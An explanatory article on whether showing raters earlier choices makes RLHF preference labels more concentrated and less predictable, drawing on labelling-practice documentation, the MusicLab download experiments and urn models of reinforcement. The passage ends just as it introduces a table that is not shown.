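# Does showing raters earlier choices concentrate human preference data?

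## How preference labels are collected and how earlier choices can reach a rater

A preference label records that a rater judged one output of an AI model better than another for the same prompt (the request a user typed in). Developers of chatbots and image generators collect these labels by the hundred thousand because nobody knows how to write a formula for a good answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. Developers use the labels in reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. They first train a reward model on the labels to give high scores to the kind of output raters chose and low scores to the kind they passed over. The reward model can then score outputs that no person has looked at, and the developers use those scores to train the chatbot or image generator.

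Seeing other people's choices can change what someone picks. In the MusicLab experiments of 2004 to 2007, song downloads became more unequal and harder to predict when visitors to a music site could see how often others had downloaded each song. Shown choices, meaning any information about earlier raters' choices that a rater sees before deciding, might do the same to preference labels. They might also have very little effect, since comparing two chatbot answers side by side is not much like browsing a list of songs.

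### What raters normally see

Raters usually see two answers side by side. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes two common rating formats, a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale with no midpoint, on which the rater must favor one answer. Developers often reduce these ratings to a win or loss before training on them. Ordinary users also supply labels when they choose the better of two ChatGPT replies or pick one of several pictures from the image generator Midjourney.

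Large companies disclose little about how they collect preference data. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model released with all of its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Meta's paper on its Llama 3 models, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), reports that each prompt got two responses, each from a different model, and that raters could edit the response they chose. But *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' documentation, found no information on how many annotators worked on the Llama models.

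NVIDIA has been more open. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) released more than 40,000 comparisons by over 6,400 raters, along with the raters' instructions. A rater gets the conversation so far and two responses. The rater scores each response on five scales, such as correctness and verbosity, then picks one of six grades of preference (or declares neither response valid) and justifies the pick in a sentence or two. Raters may use a search engine but not a chatbot. Each comparison is judged by three to five raters, who must work independently.

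In *WorldJen* (2026), a benchmark for video generators, raters compare two clips labeled "Video A" and "Video B", without the models' names. The software shuffles left and right for every pair and disables the voting buttons until both clips are playing.

This process is close to the independent condition of an experiment, in which people choose without seeing what others chose. People who study crowd work treat showing workers others' choices as a hazard. In the *Proceedings of the CSCW 2021 Workshop* (2021), Draws, Rieger and colleagues offer a checklist of cognitive biases for anyone who commissions labels, and one item is whether the task gives workers "some notion of other people's evaluation". A project that displayed earlier choices would therefore depart from the practice developers describe publicly, though nobody outside the labelling companies can say how uniform that practice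 is.

### How many people judge the same pair

A count can only build up on a pair of outputs if several people judge that pair, and often just one does. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, a single contractor labelled most comparisons because of cost. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports one annotator per prompt for two well-known public datasets, Anthropic's HH and the more international PRISM. It also introduces Community Alignment, a dataset in which at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. Image datasets can have more annotators, and *HPSv3* (2025) reports 9 to 19 for each pair of pictures. At the other extreme is LMArena, a public site where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots on their own prompts, and around 70% of each month's prompts are new.

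If each pair gets only one label, there is no later rater to influence, and if it gets five, the last rater would see at most four earlier choices. Either way, raters' choices have little room to build on each other over a long sequence, as listeners' choices can when a song becomes popular.

Choices can still accumulate on anything that recurs across pairs, most obviously the model's name. The raters in *WorldJen* cast 2,696 votes on 750 pairs, about 3.6 per pair. But each vote compared two of only six models, so each model took part in roughly 900 votes if the votes were spread evenly. If the screen had shown names and running records, raters would have seen totals in the hundreds even on pairs that nobody had judged before. Choices can also accumulate on a style, if raters hear that long answers or answers with headings tend to win, or on a position on a public leaderboard.

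Earlier choices also affect which answers raters are offered. In PRISM, the model that a rater preferred in the first turn of a conversation wrote all the candidate answers for the later turns. This happened without the rater learning anyone else's opinion, so labels that cluster on one model don't by themselves prove that raters copied each other.

### The routes by which earlier choices arrive

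The simplest way to show earlier choices is to put a running count beside each answer. None of the labelling projects above reports doing this, but some preference data comes from sites that do. Wang and colleagues mention older preference datasets that draw on online forums and on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites that displays each answer's score next to it. Such a site can also sort answers by votes, which gives visitors roughly the same information as the counts and determines which answer they reach first.

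Inside labelling operations, earlier choices are more likely to reach a rater through review. In HumanSignal's *Review annotations in Label Studio*, part of the manual for a commercial labelling tool, reviewers check labels that other people have made or that a model has predicted. According to another HumanSignal guide, a reviewer who rejects a label can send it back to the annotator to fix, so the annotator answers again after someone else has judged the first answer. *Cheems* (2025), a project on reward models for Chinese, mixes independent and dependent steps. Two annotators label each prompt without seeing each other's work, and where they disagree, they discuss it until they agree under the written guidelines. A second team then verifies 30% of the labels, and a third team verifies another 30%.

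A software setting may determine whether ordinary annotators can see their colleagues' labels. According to HumanSignal's *User roles and permissions*, annotators on the enterprise edition of Label Studio can view at most their own project data, and only if the project settings allow it. The free edition can give each annotator a separate tab of tasks, but this does not completely isolate them, according to an answer on the Label Studio community forum.

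The earlier choice shown to a rater can also come from a model. Argilla, another labelling tool, can display a model's predictions as pre-filled responses with a sparkle icon, according to its guide *Annotate your dataset*, and its reference pages list rankings among the things a model can suggest. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of reward models, a language model marked responses as correct or incorrect in advance, to save human annotators time on questions with objective answers. The Skywork team also put human-labelled pairs, at most eight at a time, into the prompts of language models that were about to judge similar pairs. A rater may see a model's suggestion as another opinion, but it passes on earlier raters' choices only to the extent that the model learned from them.

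Raters can see public leaderboards before they start rating. Arena (formerly LMArena) publishes rankings that any visitor can read, but it hides the models' names until the visitor has voted, and votes cast with the names visible do not count towards the official rankings. A leaderboard can therefore sway a counted vote only if the voter recognises a model by how it writes.

Finally, earlier choices can reach raters through conversation. For *PLLuM* (2025), a family of Polish language models, trainers held group debriefings so that annotators would interpret the guidelines the same way. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, cites a shared chat room where OpenAI's researchers answered labellers' questions about edge cases, and a Slack channel that Anthropic kept for discussing hard cases. No interface logs choices shared this way, so labels can be dependent even when raters saw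 no earlier choices on screen.

### Why a rater might follow, and at what point

Social psychologists distinguish two reasons for following other people. Under informational influence, a person treats others' choices as evidence. For example, a rater who sees that nine colleagues preferred the answer with the lower drug dose might think some of them looked the dose up. Under normative influence, a person wants to agree, or at least not to stand out, regardless of what the others know.

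Raters have practical reasons to agree. Coyne notes that OpenAI used 75% agreement with its own researchers as a soft threshold when selecting labellers for InstructGPT. For each comparison, Wang and colleagues keep only the three labels that agree most with each other. A rater who suspects that disagreeing could lose them work has a reason to copy a visible majority, even when sure that the majority is wrong. Checking the answer independently should weaken informational influence, but it wouldn't reduce this incentive to conform. Making labels untraceable to individual raters might reduce it.

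Either kind of influence affects raters more when they have no firm view of their own. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on whether RLHF data reflects genuine preferences, argue that people often construct a preference on the spot from contextual cues, especially on questions about values. A vote count would be a strong cue. They also grant that raters probably do have stable preferences in many comparisons where the answers clearly differ in quality, so showing the majority choice probably matters least when one answer is plainly broken.

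Earlier choices can also influence a person at two points. They can change which options the person examines (an exposure effect) or the person's verdict on options already examined (a judgment effect). Someone facing a long list of songs will try a few, and popularity can determine which ones. A rater comparing two answers has both on the screen, which removes most, but perhaps not all, of the exposure effect. Responses in HelpSteer3-Preference average about 1,700 characters, and a rater for Community Alignment has four candidates to read. A rater who sees that most people chose the first could skim the rest. The locked voting buttons in *WorldJen* and the written justifications that NVIDIA asks for make skimming harder.

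If download counts made music choices more unequal mainly by steering what people listened to, the MusicLab results carry over poorly to pairwise labels. They carry over much better if the counts also changed what people thought of songs they had already heard.

### Measuring concentration and unpredictability

An option's share is the fraction of all choices that went to it, and concentration is how unequally the choices fall across the options. Concentration is usually measured with the Gini coefficient. For n options whose shares add up to 1, this is the sum of the absolute differences in share between each pair of options, divided by n.

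If raters choose among four answers in shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10%, the six pairwise differences between the shares are 10, 20, 30, 10, 20 and 10 percentage points. These add up to 100 points, or 1, and dividing by the number of answers gives a Gini coefficient of 0.25. The coefficient would be 0 if the four shares were equal and 0.75, the highest value possible with four answers, if raters all chose the same one.

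A pair of answers with only one label always scores 0.5, the highest possible value for two answers, because the chosen answer has the whole share. Five raters who split three to two, the most even split possible, still produce a score of 0.1. With so few labels, some concentration appears even when raters decide alone, so a fair test of showing earlier choices should compare the results with an independent condition that has the same number of choices.

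Measuring unpredictability takes more than one run. Experimenters can set up several worlds, which are parallel groups that start alike and whose members see only their own group's choices. Unpredictability is the average difference in an option's share between two worlds. Suppose a second world gives the same four answers 10, 20, 30 and 40%, the reverse of the first. Concentration is 0.25 in both worlds, but the shares differ by 30, 10, 10 and 30 points, so unpredictability is 20 points. If the second world had repeated the first, concentration would still be 0.25 but unpredictability would be zero. A developer with one dataset has only one world, and can measure how lopsided the labels are but not whether a rerun would have favoured the same answers.

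### When dependence does harm

Whether any of this is a defect depends on what the labels are for. Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators. They can extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to judge. They can supply evidence, either about a fact or about what a community believes or prefers. Or they can represent the public, with some authority to decide how a system behaves. Coyne applies these roles to how annotators are selected and instructed and how their answers are pooled. Coyne doesn't apply them to showing raters earlier choices, but each has a fairly clear implication for that practice.

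Copying earlier choices most directly weakens labels as evidence. Suppose three raters, working alone, each pick the factually correct answer 70% of the time. A majority of the three will then be right about 78% of the time. If the second and third copy the first, the majority is right only 70% of the time, and the dataset records perfect agreement, which makes the label look more reliable than it is. Copying can also distort evidence about a community's opinions. If people divide 60 to 40 on whether a joke is offensive, the labels should capture that split, but copying could turn it into 90 to 10. Coyne sees a mild version of the problem in Anthropic's Slack channel, where discussions mixed the designers' judgment with the annotators', although the company otherwise seemed to want the annotators' own judgment.

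Annotators whose authority comes from representing a population also need to judge separately. Coyne objects to calibrating a representative sample against the designers or overruling its members, because such steps "suppress the independence that is the precondition for authority". Copying other annotators differs from obeying the designers, but a panel that follows its first few members no longer represents the people it was drawn from.

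When labels are meant to extend the designers' judgment, the designers may want raters to follow earlier choices. OpenAI's researchers stated in the InstructGPT paper that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. If a company wants a neutral tone in every reply, a rater who studies how the designers handled similar cases is learning the job, and the company can treat most disagreement as noise. Seeing the designers' choices helps the rater, but a tally of other raters' votes helps only if those raters understood the company's standard. If the first few misread it, later raters will learn the mistake from the tally.

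## The music download experiments

A market's history happens only once, so sales figures can't show whether a hit song would have become a hit again. To test this, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) ran the same small market many times in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They built MusicLab, a website where visitors could listen to songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked for free. Between October 2004 and March 2005, 14,341 people took part in two experiments. Most were teenagers and young adults from the United States who came through Bolt, a website popular with that age group.

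### How the site worked

The menu offered 48 songs, listed by band and title. A visitor who clicked on a song heard it, rated it from one star ("I hate it") to five ("I love it"), and then chose whether to download it before going back to the menu. Visitors could play and download as many songs as they wanted, but they had to play a song before downloading it. The music was obscure. The researchers excluded bands that toured widely, and when they showed the list to a student-radio DJ and to Bolt's music editor, neither recognised any of the bands or songs.

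The site sent a fifth of visitors to the independent condition, where they saw only the names. It sent a tenth to each of eight worlds, where the menu also showed how many earlier visitors in the same world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero. This gave each experiment about 1,400 people in the independent condition and about 700 in each world. The researchers made the independent group twice as large as each world so that they could split it randomly in half and see how much two groups differ when nobody sees any counts.

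The two experiments displayed the songs differently. In experiment 1, the songs appeared in a grid of 16 rows and three columns, and the site shuffled their order for each visitor, so a song's download count didn't affect its position. In experiment 2, the songs appeared in a single column. In the eight worlds, the site sorted that column by downloads, with the most downloaded song at the top. Visitors in the independent condition saw the songs in random order.

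A download differs somewhat from a preference label, because downloading one song doesn't mean rejecting another, and visitors gave no opinion on most of the songs. In the paper's supplement, *Supporting Online Material for Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability* (2006), Salganik and colleagues report that visitors played fewer than four songs on average, and that the median visitor played one and downloaded none.

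### More unequal and harder to predict

Downloads were more concentrated in all sixteen worlds than in the matching independent condition, according to *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009). In experiment 1, the Gini coefficients of the eight worlds ranged from 0.28 to 0.42, compared with 0.24 for independent choices. In experiment 2, they ranged from 0.45 to 0.56, all higher than in experiment 1, compared with 0.19 for independent choices. Sample size doesn't explain the gaps between the worlds and the independent conditions, because the researchers calculated the independent figures on groups about the size of one world.

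Visitors used the counts to decide what to play. In experiment 1, a visitor had about a 20% chance of playing the song that was then most popular and about a 7% chance of playing a song of average popularity. In experiment 2, these chances were almost 50% and about 5%.

Success also became less predictable. *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012), a reanalysis of the experiments, lists the original unpredictability scores. With 48 songs, the average share is about 2.1% of downloads. In experiment 2, a song's share differed by an average of about 1.3 percentage points between two worlds, compared with 0.4 points between two random halves of the independent group. In experiment 1, the figures were 0.8 and 0.5. Unpredictability was about 50% higher in experiment 2 than in experiment 1, though Salganik and Watts note that this increase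 just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p of about 0.06). The differences between worlds and independent groups are clearly significant.

The songs that did best in the independent condition rarely did badly in any world, and the worst rarely did well. But the choices people made alone helped only modestly in predicting the results of a particular world. Salganik and Watts tried to predict each song's share in a world of experiment 2. Guessing that all 48 songs would do equally well gave a total error of 0.77, on a scale where the worst possible score is 2. Using the shares from the independent condition reduced the error to 0.65, a 16% improvement.

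Salganik and colleagues attribute the jump in inequality from experiment 1 to experiment 2 to a stronger social signal. They may be right, but the effect of the signal can't be separated from that of the layout. In experiment 2, the song with the most downloads was also at the top of the screen, and people tend to click on whatever is at the top. Krumme and colleagues found this even in the independent condition, where the order was random and no counts were shown. No group saw a list sorted by downloads with the counts hidden, so nobody knows how much of the extra inequality came from position alone. The participants also differed, because the researchers recruited through different parts of Bolt. In experiment 1, 36% were female, against 74% in experiment 2, though the researchers doubt that this mattered much.

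Experiment 1 therefore gives cleaner evidence of the effect of download counts alone. The average Gini coefficient in that experiment rose from 0.24 to about 0.34. Experiment 1 also better matches a labelling screen that shows a tally beside each of two answers in shuffled positions, while Experiment 2 is more like a question-and-answer site that moves the most upvoted answer to the top.

### A different crowd

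To check whether teenagers copy each other more than other people do, Salganik and Watts ran a third experiment in March and April 2005 with 2,930 people, whom they recruited mainly by emailing participants in an earlier, unrelated study. According to the notes released with the data, *Data from Success and Failure in Cultural Markets* (Salganik, 2008), 63% of the new participants were 25 or older, compared with 10% in experiment 2. More of them also lived outside the United States. The menu worked as in experiment 2, but there were only two worlds and one independent condition.

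Downloads in the two worlds of experiment 3 were about as unequal as in experiment 2, and again more unequal than independent choices, which had a Gini coefficient of 0.27, but different songs were popular. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad, finished in the bottom half in six of the eight worlds of experiment 2, but came fifth and sixth in the two worlds of experiment 3. Across all 48 songs, the correlation between average ranks in experiments 2 and 3 was 0.52. It was 0.93 between experiments 1 and 2, which had similar participants but different displays. This suggests that the display mainly affected how concentrated the downloads were, while the choice of participants mainly affected which songs tended to lead.

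Unpredictability seems to have been lower in experiment 3 than in experiment 2. Salganik and Watts suspect this is because participants in experiment 3's two worlds played an average of 7.2 songs, compared with 3.5 in experiment 2, so good songs were less likely to go unnoticed. If they are right, results should be even more predictable when people examine every option, as raters are meant to do in pairwise comparisons. The evidence is weak, because two worlds provide only one pair to compare and the participants in the two experiments also differed in age, nationality and taste.

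### Starting from false counts

The download counts shown in these three experiments were accurate. Salganik and Watts then ran a fourth experiment, described in *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), to test the effect of false counts. It had 12,207 participants, including those in a start-up period during which songs built up real downloads. The researchers then inverted the ranking in two worlds. The most popular song received the count and list position of the least popular, the second most popular received those of the 47th, and so on. The top song, which had 128 downloads, now appeared last with 9, and the bottom song, which had 9, appeared first with 128. A third world kept its true counts. The site then added new downloads accurately in all three worlds. According to Salganik's notes, 9,996 people took part after the start-up period, about 2,000 in each world and 4,000 in an independent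 condition.

In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, van de Rijt (2019) found that the best song recovered in both inverted worlds. Among the second half of participants, it beat the song that had taken its place by 99 downloads to 58 in one world and by 75 to 74 in the other. The overall ranking recovered less completely. The rank correlation between songs' success and their appeal in the independent condition was 0.82 in the world with true counts, but only 0.40 and 0.45 in the inverted worlds.

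People also downloaded about a quarter fewer songs in the inverted worlds (2,197 and 2,160) than in the world with true counts (2,898). Salganik's totals suggest that roughly half of this drop came from visitors playing about 13% fewer songs, and half from their downloading a smaller fraction of the songs they played. Perhaps they started with the songs at the top, didn't much like them, and left.

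Van de Rijt is more optimistic about recovery than the correlations might suggest. The inversion created 24 pairs of songs that swapped counts, and in 20 of them it put the song with less independent appeal ahead. In all 20, and in both worlds, the false lead shrank afterwards. In most of them the better song then got more new downloads than the worse one, despite its lower count. The experiment stopped while the leads were still shrinking, and van de Rijt concedes that some pairs might never have recovered fully.

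If the first few raters in a labelling project misread the guidelines, the false lead they created would be much smaller than 128 to 9, but far fewer people would follow to correct it. About 2,000 people visited each inverted world, while a pair of chatbot answers might get five labels in total.

### Did the counts change what people thought of the songs?

All the results above could be an exposure effect, since visitors could download only songs they had played. It is harder to establish whether the counts also changed people's judgments of songs they had already heard.

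Krumme and colleagues divide a visit to MusicLab into two steps, choosing a song to play and then deciding whether to download it, and conclude that social influence matters only in the first. Their main evidence comes from the independent condition of experiment 2. Across the 48 songs, how often people clicked on a title was almost unrelated to the share of listeners who downloaded the song (an R² of 0.012, meaning that one accounts for about 1% of the variation in the other). They take this to suggest that "the perception of quality is not subject to social influence."

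Nobody in the independent condition saw download counts, so its data can't show how counts affect verdicts. The missing correlation shows only that a catchy title doesn't predict a good song. Krumme and colleagues also built a simulation in which counts affect only what people play, and it came close to the inequality and unpredictability of the real worlds. This makes their account plausible, but they don't report a simulation in which counts also affect verdicts, and such a simulation might have fitted the data equally well.

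A more direct check is to ask how often people downloaded the songs they played, with and without counts. Salganik's totals give these rates:

| Experiment | Downloads per play, counts shown | Downloads per play, independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (shuffled grid) | 0.302 | 0.293 |
| 2 (sorted list) | 0.401 | 0.388 |
| 3 (older participants) | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| 4, true counts | 0.201 | 0.169 |
| 4, inverted counts | 0.176 and 0.171 | 0.169 |

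(Salganik and Watts print 0.377 for the independent condition of experiment 2, but the totals in the same table work out to 0.388.)

In every row, people who saw download counts downloaded a larger share of the songs they played. The difference is small enough to be chance in experiments 1 and 2, but not in experiment 3, where the share was about a third higher. At first sight, a high count seems to have made a song sound better to them.

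Another explanation is that the counts helped people find better songs. If visitors play the good songs more often, downloads per play will rise even if nobody changes their mind about any particular song. This effect can be large. In the simulation of experiment 2 by Krumme and colleagues, listeners have a fixed chance of downloading each song, yet downloads rise from about 39 per 100 plays to about 51 when the simulation is extended to 100,000 plays.

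The fourth experiment offers some support for this. True counts raised the rate from 0.169 to 0.201, but inverted counts, which at first sent people towards the worse songs, hardly raised it. So the presence of counts alone didn't make people download much more of what they heard. This doesn't rule out an effect on judgment, because people steered towards worse songs should download a smaller share of what they hear than independent listeners do, yet they downloaded a slightly larger one. That might be because the good songs later recovered, or because the false counts made people slightly more likely to download the weak songs they heard.

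Answering the question requires comparing the same song at different levels of popularity. *Observational Learning and Demand for Search Goods* (Hendricks, Sorensen and Wiseman, 2012) does this with the data from experiments 1 and 2. It tests whether a visitor who played a song in one of the worlds was more likely to download it if its share of that world's downloads was high at the time. To separate the effect of popularity from the song's own appeal, it holds fixed the fraction of listeners who downloaded the same song in the independent condition.

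Popularity strongly affected which songs people played. In experiment 2, a song whose share was 10 percentage points higher was about 11 points more likely to be played. But once someone had played it, the higher share made a download about 2 points less likely. In experiment 1, the same difference in share made a download about 1.5 points more likely, which is well within the margin of error (from roughly 1 point less likely to 4 points more likely). Hendricks and colleagues conclude that the counts mainly affected what people listened to, and these results support that claim much better than the correlation between titles and downloads does.

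The negative result in experiment 2 is odd, since popularity seems unlikely to have put people off. Hendricks and colleagues attribute it to a change in the audience. Someone who picks a song by its title has probably noticed something they like, such as a hint of a favourite genre. A song at the top of the chart also attracts people who would never have picked it by title, and they are harder to please.

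This explanation makes sense, but it weakens the test. If a high count made every listener like a song slightly more, but also drew in listeners who were less likely to enjoy it, the two effects could cancel out. Because people in MusicLab chose what they heard, we can't distinguish this from the counts having no effect on judgment. We could distinguish them with an experiment that assigned songs to listeners at random and varied the counts. Pairwise labelling is close to that design, since raters don't choose which answers they get.

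An average near zero could also hide opposite results for different songs. Lynn, Walker and Peterson (2016), in *Is Popular More Likeable?*, looked for this in the MusicLab data and found that popularity made people like a song more only if it was one of the lower-quality songs. That contradicts the claim that influence stopped at the first step. It also fits the small surplus of downloads per play in the inverted worlds, where the counts made those songs look popular. If labels behaved the same way, a vote count would most help a mediocre answer that got ahead early, which is the case a developer would least want.

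The counts probably worked mostly by steering people towards certain songs, with only a small average effect, if any, on verdicts. The largest gap in downloads per play is less settled than the others because Hendricks and colleagues did not extend their same-song test to experiment 3.

Even a firm finding that there was no effect on judgment in MusicLab would be weak evidence about raters who have a reason to agree with each other. Visitors decided in private whether to download a song and faced no penalty for unusual taste, so Krumme and colleagues describe the influence in this market as informational, not normative.

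### How better rankings can go with more inequality

To test whether early luck decided which songs won, as the original results can suggest, Van de Rijt split the downloads in each world of experiments 1 and 2 into an earlier and a later half, then compared each half with the ranking of songs in the independent condition. The later half matched that ranking more closely in 15 of the 16 worlds.

In experiment 1, the average rank correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.78. Van de Rijt also drew random samples of independent choices of about the same size, which had a correlation of 0.79 for the later half, so the worlds of experiment 1 almost matched independent choice. In experiment 2, the average rose from 0.57 to 0.66, against 0.75 for the comparison samples, so sorting the list preserved more of the effect of early luck. In the one world where the correlation fell, a song called "Lockdown" stayed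 ahead of "She Said", which led in all seven other worlds. Van de Rijt accepts that this conflicts with self-correction, but can't tell whether it was more than noise.

The counts made success more unequal and less predictable, but popularity can still follow quality more closely with them, partly because they help later visitors find better songs. Early visitors had little to guide them. They sampled a few of the 48 songs, missed many of the best ones, and downloaded the best of what they heard. Later visitors saw counts that already contained some information about quality, so they mostly played better songs, and their downloads made the counts even more informative.

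A rank correlation depends only on the order of the songs, while the Gini coefficient depends on the size of the gaps between their download shares. Suppose four songs would get 30, 27, 23 and 20% of downloads if everyone chose alone, which gives a Gini coefficient of 0.085. If people can see download counts, the shares might become 55, 25, 13 and 7%, which raises the coefficient to 0.39. The order is the same in both cases, so the rank correlation between them is perfect, but the top song now gets nearly eight times as many downloads as the bottom one instead of one and a half times as many.

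Unpredictability can also stay high while the order improves, because it too depends on shares. If "She Said" takes 12% of downloads in one world and 20% in another, it could rank first in both, but its share differs by 8 percentage points.

Concentration and unpredictability might diverge further over a longer run. Salganik and Watts saw the Gini coefficient level off within the 700 or so visitors to each world, and did not expect much change if the experiment had continued. But in a simulation of experiment 2 by Krumme and colleagues, the Gini coefficient rose from about 0.52 to 0.69 after 100,000 plays, while unpredictability fell from 1.2 percentage points to 0.83. Real visitors might not keep behaving as the first 700 did, and the simulation assumes that counts never affect verdicts.

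How fully self-correction works also depends on how quality is measured. Van de Rijt uses downloads in the independent condition, and a song can do well on that measure because its title attracts a lot of clicks. Hendricks and colleagues use the fraction of listeners who downloaded the song, which is closer to how good it sounded. By their measure, some very good songs attracted few listeners in some worlds. The song with the highest download rate attracted between 18 and 30% of late visitors in five of the worlds of experiment 2, but only 2.5% and 3.5% in two others. Among the top quarter of songs, fewer than 4% of late visitors played the song in about a third of the outcomes.

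These songs were stuck because hardly anyone heard them. A song needs plays before it can get the downloads that would move it up the list, and listeners can't correct the ranking if they never compare the higher-ranked songs with the neglected ones. In their supplement, Salganik and colleagues write that it probably matters that the menu is much longer than the list of songs any one person plays. By contrast, a rater who reads both answers on a two-answer labelling screen has examined every option.

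## What urn and preferential-attachment models predict for labels

If raters examine every option, a lead can grow only if the tally of earlier choices changes their verdicts, and how far it grows depends on how strongly the tally affects each verdict. Mathematicians have studied this kind of feedback since the 1920s using models of balls in an urn.

### The Pólya urn

George Pólya's urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another ball of the same colour, and repeats this. To apply the idea to labels, suppose that two answers start with one vote each, and that each new rater has no opinion of their own and picks an answer with a probability equal to its share of the votes so far. Each answer's share always settles eventually, but at a random value, as Pemantle notes in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*.

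The first new vote is equally likely to go to answer A or answer B. If it goes to A, A has two of the three votes, and the next rater picks A with a probability of two thirds. The chance that A gets both of the first two new votes is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance that B gets both is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for an even split. For any number of new votes, every possible split is equally likely, so after 100 of them, A is as likely to have received 3 as 50 or 97.

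In the long run, A's share is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 100%. It would differ between two worlds by 33 percentage points on average, and the Gini coefficient would average 0.25, even though nothing distinguishes the two answers. If the raters flipped coins independently, A's share would end up near 50% in every world, and the Gini coefficient would be near zero.

Early votes matter most because each later vote moves the share less. If the urn starts with ten votes for each answer instead of one, the final share lands between 29 and 71% about 95% of the time. A project that wants to show tallies could therefore limit the distortion by collecting some independent votes first.

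Few pairs of answers get 100 labels, but this kind of copying would show up even with five. Five raters who behaved like the Pólya urn would all agree a third of the time, compared with 6% for five independent coin flips.

A developer can't tell from a single tally whether raters copied each other. As Franchini (2025) explains in *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth*, the Pólya urn generates the same sequences, with the same probabilities, as a process without copying, in which a number between 0 and 1 is drawn at random and every rater then independently chooses A with that probability. If the tally is 80 votes for A and 20 for B, the developer can't identify the process even from the exact order of the votes. That would require a second world or an independent condition.

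### Why growth models produce larger winners

In several better-known models, popular items also tend to become more popular. Yule used one in 1925 to explain why a few genera contain very many species. Simon applied the idea to word frequencies in 1955, Price to scientific citations in 1976, and Barabási and Albert to links between web pages in 1999. Barabási and Albert called the mechanism preferential attachment because new links tend to attach to pages that already have many.

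These models produce heavy tails, in which a few items collect hundreds or thousands of times as much as a typical one. This happens only if new items keep arriving. In Simon's model of a text, the next word is new with a fixed probability a. Otherwise it repeats a randomly chosen earlier word, so common words get repeated more often. The number of words that occur k times then falls roughly in proportion to 1/k^(1 + 1/(1 − a)). If a is 0.1, words that occur 200 times are about a quarter as numerous as words that occur 100 times. The oldest words have had the most time to accumulate repeats, while new words keep adding to the rare ones.

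If new words stop arriving, Simon's rule becomes a Pólya urn for the words already in use. A fixed pair of answers likewise gains no new options. Feedback can make the split between the two answers very lopsided, but these models give no reason to expect a heavy tail in votes on a pair. They better fit a question-and-answer site where people keep posting new answers to an old question.

### When an inferior answer can keep its lead

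Real raters have opinions, so the chance that the next one picks an answer won't simply equal that answer's share of earlier choices. The response curve gives this chance for every possible share. In 1980, Hill, Lane and Sudderth worked out how shares behave for a wide range of curves.

Suppose an answer has 60% of the votes. If the next rater has a 70% chance of picking it, its share will tend to rise, and if the chance is 50%, its share will tend to fall. The share can settle only where it equals that chance, and it will stay there only if small deviations tend to correct themselves. In the Pólya urn, the chance equals the share at every value, so the share can settle anywhere.

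Van de Rijt uses this comparison to determine when an inferior option can lock in. An option is inferior here if at most half of people would choose it without knowing others' choices. It can keep its lead only if the probability that the next person chooses it is at least as high as its share of choices so far.

In his example, 15% of people would choose option A on their own, but 95% of an early group happen to choose it. The next group sees that figure and weighs it equally with their own preferences, so 55% choose A, halfway between 15% and 95%. The tally has raised support for A by 40 points, but A's lead is still smaller than in the early group. If the two groups are the same size, the third group sees a share of (95 + 55)/2 = 75%.

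If later groups follow the same halfway rule, 45% of the third group choose A and the running share falls to 65%. A loses its majority after the seventh group votes, so a tally can strongly affect every rater without causing lock-in. But a developer who stopped after five groups would record a 54% majority for an answer that only 15% of raters independently prefer.

In *The marginal majority effect*, Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues (2024) proved a precise version of van de Rijt's condition for two options. They assume that people never become less likely to choose an option as its share rises, along with a few technical conditions. An inferior option has some chance of keeping a majority forever if, at some share above 50%, the next person's probability of choosing it is higher than that share. If no such share exists, the better option will eventually gain the majority.

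Lock-in can happen even if earlier choices strongly influence raters only near an even split. Suppose raters mainly notice which answer is ahead. When the tally is even, 45% choose A and 55% choose B. A bare majority for A raises its support to 55%, a bare majority for B lowers A's support to 35%, and larger majorities make no further difference. A's share can then settle at 55%, although more people prefer B when the tally is even. Gelastopoulos and colleagues show that lock-in is possible whenever the jump in support at 50% (20 points here) is larger than the gap between the options at an even tally (10 points). A badge on the current favourite might create this kind of jump, even if raters would have ignored a count of 51 to 49.

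### Raters who average the tally with their own view

The halfway rule in van de Rijt's example is a case of linear averaging. Let p be the fraction of raters who would choose answer A alone, and let s be A's share so far. The next rater chooses A with probability

(1 − w)p + ws

where w is the weight on the tally. Raters ignore the tally if w is 0 and behave like the Pólya urn if w is 1. In van de Rijt's example, w is 0.5. Another way to think of w is as the chance that a rater copies a randomly chosen earlier vote instead of making a judgment.

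The share stops drifting when s = (1 − w)p + ws, which simplifies to s = p for any w below 1. González-Navarrete, Lambert and Vázquez Guevara (2024), in *A complete characterization of a correlated Bernoulli process*, prove that the share approaches p in the long run. Averaging therefore can't cause lock-in, and any extra concentration disappears with enough votes. But each label provides less information because it partly repeats earlier ones.

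We can measure this loss by how far A's share tends to stray from p. With n independent labels, the variance of the share is p(1 − p)/n. Let V be the variance of A's vote count after n labels under averaging. Another label increases V by its own variance, p(1 − p), plus 2wV/n, which is twice its covariance with the existing count. If V grows in proportion to n, so that V = cn, then c = 2wc + p(1 − p), which gives c = p(1 − p)/(1 − 2w).

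Dividing the variance of the count by n² gives the variance of the share, which is p(1 − p)/(n(1 − 2w)). So n labels estimate the share about as precisely as n(1 − 2w) independent ones, and 100 labels at w = 0.25 are equivalent to about 50. This approximation works only for w below 1/2. At w = 1/2 and above, González-Navarrete and colleagues show that the variance shrinks more slowly than 1/n, so each additional label adds less and less information.

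The table gives the number of independent labels that would be equally informative, assuming the first rater judges alone. It also shows how much a tally must grow, on average, to halve an early error.

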